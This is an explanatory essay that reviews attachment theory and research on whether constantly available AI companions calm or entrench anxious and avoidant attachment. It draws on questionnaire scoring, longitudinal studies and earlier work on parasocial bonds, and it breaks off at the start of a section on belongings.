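# Does always-available AI companionship reinforce insecure attachment?

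## Attachment patterns, AI companions and what "reinforce" would mean

Attachment theory describes the bonds people form with those they turn to for comfort and protection. It started with infants and their parents, and since the 1980s researchers have also applied it to adult couples. Adults high in attachment anxiety fear that the people they love will reject or abandon them, and they look for constant reassurance. Those high in attachment avoidance feel uneasy with closeness and prefer to rely on themselves. Psychologists call people who are high in either or both insecurely attached.

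AI companions, such as Replika, are chatbots that companies build for an ongoing emotional relationship with the user. They reply at any hour and rarely turn anyone away, which is roughly what an anxiously attached person wants from a partner and seldom gets. Researchers disagree about whether such a companion calms insecure people or keeps them insecure, partly because they use "reinforce" to mean several different things.

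### From infants to adults

The British psychoanalyst John Bowlby (1907–1990) wanted to explain why infants cry, cling and search frantically when they lose sight of their parents. Psychoanalysts of the time considered this behavior an immature defense against emotional pain, but Bowlby noticed that the young of many other mammals do the same. According to the University of Illinois' *Adult Attachment Theory and Research*, he proposed that natural selection favored infants who stayed close to an adult able to feed and protect them. The mechanism works a little like a thermostat that regulates closeness instead of temperature. The child plays and explores while the caregiver is near and responsive. When the caregiver leaves or something frightens the child, the child looks around, then calls, then screams, and stops once the caregiver is back.

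Bowlby's colleague Mary Ainsworth found that children differ in how they do this. In a procedure called the strange situation, she and her students brought 12-month-olds and their parents into a laboratory, separated them and reunited them. About 60% of the children got upset when the parent left and settled quickly when the parent returned. Ainsworth called them secure. Up to 20% became extremely distressed and were hard to soothe afterwards, and seemed to want both to be comforted and to punish the parent for leaving. Another 20% or so showed little distress and ignored the returning parent, sometimes playing with toys instead. Later measurements of heart rate and stress hormones suggest that these avoidant children were also upset but hid it. The secure children tended to have responsive parents, while the others more often had parents whose care was insensitive, inconsistent or rejecting.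 Bowlby proposed that a child uses such experiences to build a working model, which is a set of expectations about whether others will be there and whether the child is worth caring for.

The psychologists Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver extended Ainsworth's three patterns to adults in *Romantic love conceptualized as an attachment process* (1987). They wrote a short paragraph for each pattern and had people choose the one that best fitted their love life. Again about 60% came out secure, about 20% avoidant and about 20% anxious. The match with the infant figures is less impressive than it looks, because Hazan and Shaver had modeled the paragraphs on the infant types and people could choose only from those three.

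In 1998 Kelly Brennan and colleagues collected a large number of statements about relationships and looked at which ones tended to get similar answers from the same person. The statements fell into two groups, one about anxiety and one about avoidance. The older attachment types can be described as combinations of the two: secure people are low on both, preoccupied people are high on anxiety only, dismissing people are high on avoidance only, and fearful people are high on both. Raby, Fraley and Roisman's *Categorical or Dimensional Measures of Attachment?* reviews the same kind of analysis for more than 1,000 infants in the strange situation, more than 3,000 interviews with adults, and questionnaires. Each time two dimensions were enough, and people varied along them by degree, with no natural breaks between types.

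### What makes a bond an attachment

A person can be fond of a colleague for years without being attached to them in this sense. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists four markers of attachment that researchers look for.

An attachment bond has four markers. The first is seeking closeness, as when a woman on a work trip texts her husband from every airport even though she has little to tell him. The second is a safe haven, the person someone calls first after a frightening diagnosis. The third, a secure base, is less visible because it shows in what people do elsewhere, as when a student takes a job abroad because she knows her parents will help if it goes wrong. The last is separation distress, the sadness and longing of the first weeks after a partner moves out. Fraley and Shaver (2000) report in *Adult Romantic Attachment* that romantic bonds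 took about two years on average to acquire these functions, so not every couple has an attachment bond.

De Freitas argues that users of AI companions display all four markers, but concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative. That matters because the secure base distinguishes a bond that helps someone go out into the world from one that is merely hard to leave.

Separation distress is also hard to interpret. Some theorists regard prolonged distress after a loss as the best sign that an attachment existed. But Fraley and Shaver point out that anxious people suffer more from separations than secure people do, so by this measure they would seem the most attached. For this reason, Ainsworth preferred not to speak of the "strength" of an attachment. *Strong but insecure* keeps the word but distinguishes whether someone serves as an attachment figure at all from how secure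 the bond feels. A user who grieves when a chatbot changes may have an unusually deep bond with it, or may take every separation hard.

### Scoring one person

The standard questionnaire for adult attachment is the Experiences in Close Relationships scale, or ECR. Brennan and colleagues published the original 36-statement version in 1998, and Meifen Wei and colleagues cut it to 12 statements in 2007. NovoPsych's *Experience in Close Relationship Scale* (2023) includes the full short form. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six statements measure anxiety and six measure avoidance. Agreement with four of the twelve indicates security, so the scorer subtracts those ratings from 8.

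Here are the answers of an invented respondent, Dana.

| Statement, in short | Scale | Dana's rating | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Turning to my partner in need helps | Avoidance (reversed) | 6 | 2 |
| 2. I need a lot of reassurance | Anxiety | 6 | 6 |
| 3. I want closeness but pull back | Avoidance | 3 | 3 |
| 4. My partner wants less closeness than I do | Anxiety | 5 | 5 |
| 5. I go to my partner for comfort | Avoidance (reversed) | 6 | 2 |
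| 6. My wish for closeness scares people off | Anxiety | 4 | 4 |
| 7. I try not to get too close | Avoidance | 2 | 2 |
| 8. Abandonment does not worry me | Anxiety (reversed) | 2 | 6 |
| 9. I talk my problems over with my partner | Avoidance (reversed) | 5 | 3 |
| 10. An unavailable partner frustrates me | Anxiety | 6 | 6 |
| 11. A partner who gets too close makes me nervous | Avoidance | 2 | 2 |
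| 12. I fear my partner cares less than I do | Anxiety | 6 | 6 |

Dana's anxiety items add up to 33, an average of 5.5, and her avoidance items add up to 14, an average of 2.33. She likes closeness and is afraid of losing it. Fraley's *Information on the Experiences in Close Relationships-Revised (ECR-R) Adult Attachment Questionnaire* gives averages of 3.56 for anxiety and 2.92 for avoidance among more than 17,000 people who took a related, longer version online in the early 2000s. Fraley advises treating these norms with caution, but Dana is clearly well above the middle on anxiety and somewhat below it on avoidance.

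Many researchers then turn the two scores into a type. The usual way is a median split: find the score that divides the sample in half, do so for each scale, and sort people into four boxes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, described their 168 young ChatGPT users like this and got 27.4% secure, 22.3% anxious, 16.8% avoidant and 33.5% both. That is a long way from Hazan and Shaver's 60% secure, but it does not follow that young ChatGPT users are a troubled lot. A median split puts about half of any sample in the high-anxiety boxes and about half in the high-avoidance boxes. It would label at least half the people insecure in a room full of contented couples. (Wang and colleagues used the boxes only to describe the sample, and kept the full scores for their main analysis.)

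Sorting people into categories also discards most of what the questionnaire recorded. Suppose the median for anxiety is 3.6. Someone at 3.5 counts as low and someone at 3.67 counts as high, although the difference amounts to one point on one question. The person at 3.67 is also grouped with Dana, who scored 5.5. Raby and colleagues warn that splitting a dimension in two like this makes real effects harder to detect, distorts estimates of their size and raises the risk of false positives.

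Sorting people into categories causes bigger problems when the question is about change. Dana's anxiety could fall from 5.5 to 4, a large improvement, without changing her category. If everyone's anxiety rose by a full point, the median would rise too, so a researcher who recalculated it at the second survey would count as many anxious people as before. Fraley advises keeping the scores as they are, because there is no correct place to divide them.

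### How many people use AI this way

The number of people who use AI companions depends heavily on what one counts. Among apps made for companionship, De Freitas cites over 660 million users for XiaoIce, 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. Teenagers are an especially large audience. In April and May 2025, the nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily.

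Adults who turn to AI for companionship or support mostly use ordinary chatbots. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults before a trial. Some turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support every week (8%) or every day (4%), and a third had done so at least once in the previous year. Most of them (68%) had used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, and only 5% a product designed for companionship. The sample matched the census, but its members had signed up for a study of conversations with AI, so they may be keener on AI than the general population.

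The most recent American figures are similar. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A third of that group, or about 9% of online adults, think of the AI as a friend. Elon's category is broad and includes people who ask for advice on important life decisions or rehearse a difficult conversation. The pool of possible users of AI companions is also growing fast. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding from June that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier.

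So a study of Replika users covers only the most committed of the many people who use AI for companionship. Its results may not apply to someone who talks to ChatGPT about a breakup but otherwise uses it for things like recipes.

### Four claims that people confuse

Suppose Dana gets a companion app. She talks to it most nights, feels low when the service is down, and sleeps better after a conversation. A year later she takes the ECR again. People who say that AI "feeds" insecure attachment might have any of these facts in mind, and each relates to a different claim.

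The simplest claim is that insecurely attached people use AI companions more. Testing it requires an attachment questionnaire and a record of use. A positive result would not show that AI use makes people insecure, because insecurity may lead them to use it more.

A different claim is that, hour for hour, an insecure user like Dana gets more attached to the chatbot than a secure user does. Researchers measure attachment to the AI with separate questions about the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, had participants rate how sad they felt when conversations ended. They did not measure attachment style, so their trial can show whether a bond grew but not whether anyone became more anxious about people. Wang and colleagues did measure attachment style, but only once, alongside users' reports of their experiences with ChatGPT. That design can link anxiety with emotional engagement but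 can't show which influences the other.

Another claim is that AI makes insecure people feel better or worse. This concerns mood, loneliness and well-being, and the effect tonight can differ from the effect next month. Dana's better sleep is an example. It is a real benefit, but we can infer little from it about how she will react the next time a boyfriend takes six hours to answer a message.

The remaining claim is that AI companionship changes users' attachment style, meaning their usual level of anxiety and avoidance toward other people. Only this change would be reinforcement in the strict sense. The claim is also the hardest to test, because it requires measuring the same people at least twice, over a period long enough for a fairly stable trait to change.

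Measuring them twice is not enough either. Carnegie Mellon University's *Adult Attachment* lists correlations of 0.83 for avoidance and 0.80 for anxiety between two sittings of the short form, taken four weeks apart by 122 undergraduates. Those are good figures for six questions per scale, but they still leave room for regression to the mean. If the typical anxiety score is 3.56, the average in Fraley's online sample, and the average and spread stay the same from month to month, the best guess for Dana's second score is 3.56 + 0.80 × (5.5 − 3.56), or about 5.1. This figure is rough because the average comes from a different version of the questionnaire. She would be expected to drop by 0.4 with no AI, no therapy and no change in her love life, because people who score very high are often having a bad day. So if a researcher recruits anxious people, gives them a chatbot and finds them a little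 calmer a month later, the change reveals almost nothing about the chatbot's effect.

The remedy is a comparison group. Reinforcement, as the term applies from here on, is the change in ECR scores among users minus the change in a similar group without the AI:

reinforcement = (users' later score − users' earlier score) − (comparison group's later score − comparison group's earlier score)

A positive result means that the AI left people more insecure than they would otherwise have been. Suppose users' average anxiety falls from 4.8 to 4.7 while the comparison group's falls from 4.8 to 4.3. The result is −0.1 − (−0.5), or +0.4. The users became slightly less anxious, but the AI still reinforced their anxiety, because they would have improved more without it. This case worries people who think a companion keeps its users as they are. In a simple before-and-after study, it would look like a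 small success.

The comparison then depends on the groups being similar, and random assignment is the best way to make them so. People who download a companion app on their own may have just gone through a divorce, which can change attachment scores by itself. Anxiety and avoidance also need separate calculations, because a user could become less afraid of abandonment by no longer wanting much from anyone, and an average of the two would hide that.

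The questionnaire's wording can also mislead. The short form refers to romantic partners, and one of its anxiety items concerns a partner who is not available. A user who has come to see the chatbot as a partner could honestly answer that this is never a problem, and the anxiety score would fall with no change in how the user feels about people. The version Carnegie Mellon University describes avoids most of this because its instructions tell respondents to think of important people in their lives, such as spouses and close friends.

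## Why constant availability might calm insecure users or keep them insecure

An AI companion's effect on someone's fear of abandonment depends partly on what that person does in the minutes after something upsets them. Mario Mikulincer and Phillip Shaver published a model of this response in 2002. Both optimists and pessimists about AI companions can appeal to the model. They can agree that a warm reply calms people but disagree about what people learn from the reply.

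### What people do when something frightens them

Suppose a woman feels a pain in her chest or gets a curt message from her boss. *Attachment Theory and Affect Regulation* (Mikulincer, Shaver and Pereg, 2003) explains that a threat like this makes her want someone she is attached to. She may phone that person or only think of them, since adults can draw comfort from remembering someone who looked after them.

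What happens next depends on whether such a person seems available, either in the room or in her mind. If so, her distress eases and she can work on solving the problem. If not, she has to judge, often without noticing, whether it is worth trying harder. Someone who thinks it is will call again, plead or get angry until somebody responds, which psychologists call hyperactivation. Someone who expects to be hurt will drop the wish for comfort and handle the problem alone, which they call deactivation. People high in attachment anxiety tend to hyperactivate, and people high in avoidance tend to deactivate. But Mikulincer and Shaver (2016), in *Attachment in Adulthood*, hold that everyone has learned all of these responses to some degree, and that people differ in which one they use most.

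Both habits reinforce themselves. An anxious person watches closely for signs of rejection and so finds more of them. An avoidant person avoids thinking about threats and their own fear, so they rarely find out whether anyone would have helped.

Distress about things unrelated to the relationship can also affect how anxious people judge a partner. In a 2001 experiment by Pereg, people read either about a car accident or about how to build something from a hobby kit, then explained why a partner might have given away a secret. Anxious people blamed more lasting and far-reaching causes after the accident article than after the hobby article. Secure people did the opposite, and the article made no significant difference to avoidant people. So when an anxious user complains to a companion app about her boyfriend, she may really be upset about work.

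People may stick with hyperactivation even when it makes them miserable because, as Mikulincer and colleagues point out, it sometimes works. A partner who gets enough messages eventually answers one.

### Two users at 2 a.m.

At 2 a.m., Dana, the invented questionnaire respondent who scored 5.5 on anxiety and 2.33 on avoidance, still has no answer to a message she sent her boyfriend at eight. He is asleep. When she tries to think of a time he was kind, she remembers an argument instead. But he has answered late at night before, so trying harder seems worthwhile. She sends three more messages and rereads his last one for signs of coldness. At 2:40 he wakes up and writes that of course he loves her, and she falls asleep. He is short with her at breakfast, which gives her something to worry about the next night.

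With a companion app, Dana gets a warm reply within seconds and is asleep by 2:10. Her boyfriend sleeps through and is cheerful at breakfast. Both have a better night, but she has not learned that the worry would have passed by itself, and she still sees his silence as dangerous. The content of the reply matters too. If the companion suggests that he is probably asleep and asks how things turned out last time, Dana gets a way of thinking that she can use without the app. If it agrees that he is neglecting her, she may calm down tonight but watch him more closely tomorrow.

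Owen, also invented, scores 2 on anxiety and 5.5 on avoidance. He is awake because his employer announced layoffs that afternoon. His sister would pick up if he called, but as a boy he was shouted at for crying, and he still expects asking for comfort to end badly. He tells himself the job was dull anyway and watches videos until four.

A user asks an AI companion how severance pay works, which feels like using a search engine. Twenty minutes later he types that he is scared. The reply is kind and nothing bad happens. He has never told anyone this sort of thing, and his sister still doesn't know about the layoffs.

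### How a reliable responder could make people more secure

The case for a lasting benefit starts with childhood, when people learn to rely on themselves by first relying on someone else. According to Mikulincer and colleagues, a child at first calms down only with a caregiver's help, then gradually learns to comfort itself the way the caregiver did. A child who feels safe also explores and discovers that it can manage things alone. The researchers think adults can still learn in some of these ways. If so, constant availability is compatible with independence, and a companion might give Dana something she missed as a child.

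An always-available AI companion lacks the inconsistency that theorists blame for attachment anxiety. The caregivers of anxious infants tend to be unavailable at some times and intrusive at others. Clinging sometimes works, so the child keeps doing it. Anxious users have no reason to plead with or monitor a companion that answers every time. They might eventually monitor people less as well, but that is more doubtful.

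The closest experimental evidence comes from security priming, in which researchers remind people of someone who supports them, for instance with a photograph or a memory. Talking to a companion every night is a bit like a long course of priming. In a 2007 study by Katherine Carnelley and Angela Rowe, people who did priming tasks over five days came to see themselves more positively and reported larger drops in attachment anxiety than a control group. That is encouraging, but five days is short, and other priming results have been less reliable. *Does Your Love Lift Me Higher?* reports a repeat of a 2012 study in which secure relationships seemed to make people keener to explore by giving them energy, but energy did not play that role in the repeat. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) criticizes priming research as a whole, where results vary so much between studies that a new experiment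 could easily show no effect, or one in the wrong direction, even if the average effect is positive.

Priming has also done poorly outside the laboratory. In *Security priming in everyday life*, Conroy (2025) found that among 4,741 people, those who used a photo of their partner as their phone's lock screen were more secure. But when Conroy randomly assigned 306 people in relationships to add such a photo or not, adding one made no difference. Secure people were more likely to have one already. Conroy then assigned another 249 people to remove their partner's photo or keep it, and removing it lowered their security.

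A survey that finds AI companion users more or less secure than other people could reflect the same kind of selection. Losing a source of comfort might also hurt even if gaining it did little. This second point is tentative for AI companions, since a photo of a real partner is very different from a chatbot, and Conroy's experiments lasted two weeks at most.

### How easily does attachment style change?

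Even a real improvement might not last. On the prototype view of attachment, early experience leaves a lasting baseline, and people drift back toward it after good or bad periods. On the revisionist view, new experiences overwrite old ones, so a person's current level of security is the only starting point for later changes.

Suppose a good relationship lowers Dana's anxiety from 5.5 to 4.5 and then ends. On the revisionist view she stays at 4.5 until something else happens to her. On the prototype view she has a baseline of, say, 5.5, and each half-year closes part of the gap. If that part is one half, her later scores follow

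next score = 5.5 + 0.5 × (current score − 5.5)

and she goes to 5.0 after six months and 5.25 after a year.

The evidence leans toward the prototype view. Waters, Yang and colleagues followed 157 children for six years from about age 11, measuring attachment with a version of the ECR and with stories the children told. The prototype model fitted both measures best. *Developmental processes across the first two years of parenthood* reached the same conclusion about 162 first-time mothers under economic stress, who were surveyed five times in two years. Some of the mothers changed, but their attachment styles were generally stable.

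Unlike a good year, a companion keeps influencing its user. Suppose it lowers Dana's anxiety by 0.25 points every half-year while her baseline keeps pulling her back. In the formula above, the push and the pull balance at 5.0, which is 0.5 points below her baseline, because the pull each half-year is half of that gap. She would stay half a point calmer for as long as she used the app and lose most of the gain within a year or two of quitting. An annual questionnaire would show a lasting improvement while she used it, but someone would have to test her after she stopped to find out whether her working model had changed.

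### Calming someone now and changing what they expect

Psychologists who study couples make a similar distinction. In *Revising working models across time*, Arriaga, Kumashiro and colleagues (2017) proposed the Attachment Security Enhancement Model to explain how a relationship can make someone more secure. The model separates two things that partners do.

One way to respond to an insecure person is to calm them in the moment. With anxious people, this means showing commitment and soothing them. With avoidant people, it means giving them room, making requests matter-of-factly and not insisting on an emotional conversation. This protects the relationship, but the insecure expectations can remain. Arriaga and colleagues warn that reassurance alone might "feed" an anxious person's insecurity, and that always accommodating an avoidant person's distance might reinforce the avoidance.

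The other is to change those expectations. Anxious people doubt themselves, so they benefit from succeeding at something and taking the credit. Dana's boyfriend might encourage her to apply for a better job, for example. Avoidant people doubt others, so they need to depend on someone and find that they like it. Owen's sister might bring him dinner and help him plan on the day he loses his job.

*Filling the Void* (Arriaga, Kumashiro and colleagues, 2014) had already found a similar pattern among committed couples over a year. People who felt that their partner supported their personal goals later became less anxious, while those who trusted their partner later became less avoidant. This is surprising because, at any given moment, anxious people were the ones short on trust, and avoidant people were the ones who felt their goals went unappreciated. What people feel is missing from a relationship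 may therefore not be what would make them more secure.

*Self-Efficacy and Declines Over Time in Attachment Anxiety* (Arriaga, Eller and colleagues, 2020) provides a stronger test. It surveyed 137 couples six weeks before the birth of their first child and then every six months until the child was two. People who felt reassured by their partner had lower attachment anxiety in the same survey, but reassurance did not predict a decline by the next one. Feeling competent as a parent did predict a decline, while feeling close to the baby or having a competent partner did not, so the benefit seems to come from one's own sense of ability.

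This is probably the best evidence that reassurance can comfort a person without making them more secure, but it is not decisive. The study did not assign parents to feel competent, so something else may have made them both more confident and less anxious. It had only about a 74% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it found for competence, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit from reassurance. The effects of one month's reassurance could also have faded over the six-month gap.

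In the same data, average anxiety fell over the two years from 3.34 to 3.03 among the women and from 2.74 to 2.50 among the men, with no AI involved. A study of an app therefore needs a comparison group to tell whether the app contributed to any decline.

Arriaga and colleagues consider reassurance necessary but not sufficient for lasting security. Their model therefore predicts that a companion that only reassures Dana will not help her much in the long run, whereas one that also gets her to do things she is proud of might. The model does not predict that a companion will do harm. They developed it for ordinary insecurity between partners, and they note that some of its claims still lack direct tests. Someone whose insecurity disrupts daily life may need therapy.

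### How availability could keep people insecure

Constant availability might keep users insecure because relief reinforces whatever behavior came just before it. If Dana feels awful, opens the app and feels better, she is more likely to open it the next time she feels awful. Relief also reinforces seeking reassurance from her boyfriend, but he gets tired. Arriaga and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Edward Lemay and Katherine Dudley in which partners of anxious people exaggerated their affection and held back criticism. This reassured the anxious people, but their partners became less satisfied with the relationship over time.

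A companion takes this burden off the human partner, which may be its most underrated benefit. But a tired boyfriend also limits the habit, because on some nights he doesn't wake up and Dana has to get through without him. With a companion that is always available, there may be no such nights, so she gets less practice at calming herself down.

How much constant availability matters depends on the kind of help Dana gets. Mikulincer and colleagues trace hyperactivation partly to caregivers who help whether or not the child needs it, punish independence or convey that the child is helpless. They don't include answering when someone calls. A companion that checks on Dana all day and tells her that nobody else understands her fits their description quite well, but one that waits for her to write and then leaves the decision to her does not.

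Owen faces almost the opposite risk. A companion never asks him for a favor or asks why he has gone quiet, so it lets him keep more distance than any partner could. He can confide in it and still believe he depends on nobody, because it feels like using a tool. Loneliness might eventually have driven him to call his sister, but the app could relieve just enough of it that he never does.

A decent reply is that Owen avoids people because he expects closeness to end in punishment, and the companion gives him closeness without it. Avoidant people do respond to good experiences of this kind when they don't feel pushed. *Walking a Security Tightrope* (Arriaga and Kumashiro, 2019) describes a study in which avoidant people did yoga with their partner and an exercise that involved disclosing things about themselves. A month later, they were more secure than people in a control group. This may have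 worked because they had joined the study without knowing what it would involve. Owen is in a rather similar position when he asks the companion about severance pay and ends up admitting that he is scared. But the people in the study disclosed things to their partner, whereas Owen has told his sister nothing.

Companions also give users little practice in conflict. Avoidant people find it harder than others to recover after an argument. In one study that Arriaga and colleagues review, couples discussed a conflict and then something pleasant, and avoidant people's relationships were more likely to last if their partner could move on from the conflict. People learn that a relationship can survive a quarrel when they have one and make up. A companion has no plans of its own that could clash with the user's, so there is little to quarrel about. Rehearsing a difficult conversation with a companion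 may well help, provided the user then has that conversation with the person concerned.

The remaining concern is that users will come to expect too much of people. After a year of instant replies, six hours of silence from a boyfriend might feel worse than it used to. This is conjecture, and the opposite is about as plausible, because someone who can take a worry elsewhere may mind a late reply less. People also hold friends and software to different standards, and few resent a friend for answering more slowly than a search engine.

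### Why the bond might be unusually strong

All these effects would be larger if people became very attached to their companions, and De Freitas thinks they do. People can form attachments to objects, celebrities or God, especially when those close to them let them down. De Freitas argues that people become more attached to AI companions than to other nonhuman targets because the companions combine features that usually come separately, and calls them "hyper attachment objects". The comparison below puts De Freitas's features in plain words, and "Yes" covers both full and partial matches.

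| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | Humans | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to what the person does | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seems to understand feelings | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Available on demand | Yes | | Yes | | Yes |
| Seems to have an inner life | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affirms the person's feelings or views | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Unlikely to criticize or reject | | | Yes | | Yes |
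| Makes the person want to look after it | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Humans miss out on two rows, availability and freedom from judgment, and these happen to be what insecure people most want. Dana wants someone who is always there, and Owen wants someone who won't punish him for speaking. (The last row matters mainly when an app appeals to the user's care for it to keep them from leaving.)

The argument's weakness is that its result depends on which features are listed. Humans would have more matches if the list included touch, a shared household or the freedom to leave. De Freitas describes the classifications as ideal types and doesn't weight them, so we can't infer from seven matches for AI companions and five for humans how much stronger a bond to expect. The supporting evidence is more informative. Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member,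 whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. That fits the theory, since Replika has more of these features, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people who want a close bond with an AI choose Replika.

A strong bond with an AI companion is not necessarily harmful. De Freitas recommends that designers keep companions steadily available and validating, and worries more about apps that change abruptly or respond badly in a crisis. On this view, unreliability could make users anxious, much as inconsistent parents make their children anxious.

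### Does a reply count if nothing is at stake?

An AI companion gives up nothing to be warm to a user at 2 a.m., and it would say the same things to anyone. One might therefore doubt that its replies, however pleasant, give an insecure user any evidence of being worth caring for.

Partners learn most about each other in what Arriaga and colleagues call diagnostic situations, where someone freely does something that reveals their motives. In their example, a father gets up for a crying baby although both parents want to sleep, and the mother learns that he puts helping her above his own rest.

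We can express this with Bayes' rule, which describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of it if the belief is false)

Suppose Dana thinks there is a 50% chance that her boyfriend cares about her. A man who cares would drive across town to help her 80% of the time, and a man who doesn't would do it 20% of the time. If he comes, her confidence should rise to 80%, because he is four times as likely to come if he cares. If she is also 50% confident that she is worth caring for, an AI companion's kind replies should leave her at 50%, however many she gets, because it would reply kindly whether or not that were true.

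Anxious people may be especially alert to this. Arriaga and Kumashiro point out that they tend to attribute a partner's praise to charity, and so recommend sincere praise that the person can check against the facts. Dana can't check a chatbot's "You are wonderful" in this way, but she can check "You called your landlord today, which you were dreading on Monday," because she knows she made the call.

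The objection is strong against the idea that a companion can teach someone that they are lovable. But a working model also includes expectations about whether distress will pass and whether the person can cope with it, and a companion can supply evidence about those. If Dana has calmed down on forty nights out of forty, she has learned that her panic can pass, whatever the app's purpose.

It is also unclear whether people learn about love by weighing evidence, as the rule requires. Infants become secure without any theory of their parents' motives. Among the new parents, anxiety was lower when people felt they received more reassurance, but it was not significantly related to how much reassurance their partners reported giving. If feeling reassured is what helps, a user who feels cared for might benefit even if nobody is caring for them. But that result concerned anxiety at the time, where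 a companion's benefits are least disputed.

It is harder to tell whether trust in the companion would extend to people. A user who comes to trust her companion completely may conclude that other people can be relied on too, or that only the companion can. The first conclusion would make her more secure and the second would entrench her insecurity. She would report feeling close to the AI in both cases, so that report alone wouldn't show which conclusion she had reached.

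### What each account predicts

These accounts make mostly the same predictions for the first few weeks, so it will be hard to tell them apart with short studies. In the table, "falls" and "stays higher" are relative to similar people without a companion. The nothing-at-stake row assumes the user gets only comfort.

| Account | Anxious user, first weeks | Anxious user, after a year or more | Avoidant user, first weeks | Avoidant user, after a year or more |
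|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability makes people more secure | Calms down faster and pleads less with partner | Anxiety falls and stays down after the user quits | Asks for practical help, then begins to confide | Avoidance falls and the user confides more in people |
| Availability entrenches insecurity | Calms down faster but returns more and more often | Anxiety stays higher and the user copes badly when the app is down | Enjoys closeness that demands nothing | Avoidance stays higher and the app replaces confiding in people |
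| Hyper-attachment (De Freitas) | Quickly forms a strong bond with the AI | Bond persists; benefits are possible if the app is steady, and anxiety may rise if it is not | Same as for anxious users, since De Freitas does not separate the two | Same as for anxious users |
| Nothing is at stake for the AI | Feels better after each conversation | No difference in anxiety | Feels better after each conversation | No difference in avoidance |

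## Earlier research on one-sided bonds with celebrities, objects and God

Psychologists studied people's bonds with television characters, possessions and God for decades before AI companions existed. A television character can't reject its viewers, so if undemanding comfort attracts or changes insecure people, these older studies should contain signs of it. Researchers learned a good deal about the attraction but very little about whether such bonds change people.

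### Television characters and celebrities

A parasocial relationship is one person's emotional bond with someone who does not know them, such as a celebrity or a fictional character. In 1999 Tim Cole and Laura Leets asked university students about their bond with a favorite television personality. They measured the students' attachment in two ways, one of which used Hazan and Shaver's three paragraphs describing attachment styles. Anxious students had the strongest bonds and avoidant students the weakest, with secure students in between. Rain et al. (2016) cite four later papers that also link attachment anxiety to stronger bonds with television characters.

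Cohen (2004), in *Parasocial break-up from favorite television characters*, asked 381 Israeli adults how they would react if their favorite character went off the air. They expected to feel much as people do after a real breakup, and the anxiously attached expected to feel worst. Anxiously attached people take any separation hard, so this doesn't prove that they had a deeper bond with the character.

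The usual explanation for the link with anxiety is that a character is a safe substitute for a partner who might leave. MacNeill and DiTommaso (2021), in *An Attachment Perspective on Favorite Media Figures*, reasoned that anxious people should then favor warm, stable and sensitive characters. They asked 200 American and Canadian adults to name a favorite television figure and rate its personality on 16 traits. Anxious participants' favorites were no warmer, steadier or more sensitive than other people's, but they were rated as more apprehensive (a correlation of 0.33 with the viewer's anxiety), more tense (0.27), worse at reasoning (−0.25) and less self-reliant (−0.21). The largest of these correlations accounts for only about 11% of the variation between people.

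MacNeill and DiTommaso suggest that people just like characters who resemble them, and doubt that anyone feels safe with a nervous character. The second point is less certain, since support groups comfort people partly by introducing them to others with the same troubles. The researchers also measured each trait with a single question and did not ask viewers how the characters made them feel.

According to PsyPost's *People with insecure attachment are more likely to form illusory parasocial relationships*, Marina Rain and Raymond Mar found that anxious viewers favored characters who were more invested in relationships, while avoidant viewers favored autonomous characters. Resemblance can explain both results, since a character who cares intensely about relationships is rather like an anxious viewer. The anxious viewers' preference might instead mean that they want someone nurturing, which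 would seem to contradict the study above.

Avoidant people do get involved in fiction, though often in a different way. Rain (2019), in *Insecure Adult Attachment Predicts Engagement with Narrative Fiction*, found that anxiety predicted parasocial relationships with characters, while avoidance predicted identifying with them, or imagining oneself as the character. Silver and Slater (2019) found that people high in both anxiety and avoidance were the most involved in stories. They think fiction gives these people a safe place to deal with wanting closeness and fearing it. Paravati, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Social Comparison Parasocial Relationships and Attachment Style*, found a similar pattern with celebrities. Anxious people felt better about themselves through celebrities they admired, while avoidant people did so by contrasting themselves with celebrities they had mixed feelings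 about.

An older survey, *Parasocial relations and romantic attraction* (Cohen, 1997), departs more sharply from the pattern. Among students who were dating, it found stronger parasocial relationships in men who were more anxious but in women who were more secure. This could be a chance result in a subgroup, or it could mean that some people who are good at relationships have more of them, including with characters.

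A later meta-analysis of 120 studies from four decades supports that second possibility. It found no significant link between social deficiencies and parasocial relationships, and it describes these bonds as an extension of people's social lives. The findings on anxiety can still be right, because someone with a devoted partner and plenty of friends may still fear losing them. But the lonely person who retreats to the television seems less typical than the stereotype suggests.

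### What a favorite program does for a lonely viewer

Even if lonely people don't have stronger bonds overall, anyone might turn to a favorite program when lonely. Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg (2009), in *Social surrogacy*, tested this idea in four studies. The first was a survey of 701 undergraduates, according to the University at Buffalo. The students reported turning to favorite programs when they felt lonely and feeling less lonely while watching.

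People can be wrong about why they feel better, so the other three studies were experiments. When the researchers aroused the need to belong, participants spent longer on descriptions of their favorite programs but not of other programs. Thinking about a favorite program also protected people's mood and self-esteem after a threat to a close relationship. In the last study, people who thought about favorite programs had fewer thoughts of exclusion than people who thought about watching television in general or did another task (summarized in OnFiction's *Research Bulletin*, 2009).

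These comparisons make it unlikely that just any distraction would have worked as well. They support the claim that a one-sided bond can make someone feel better in the short term. The experiments were too short to show whether a student who watches the same comedy after every argument becomes less afraid of arguments.

### Belongings

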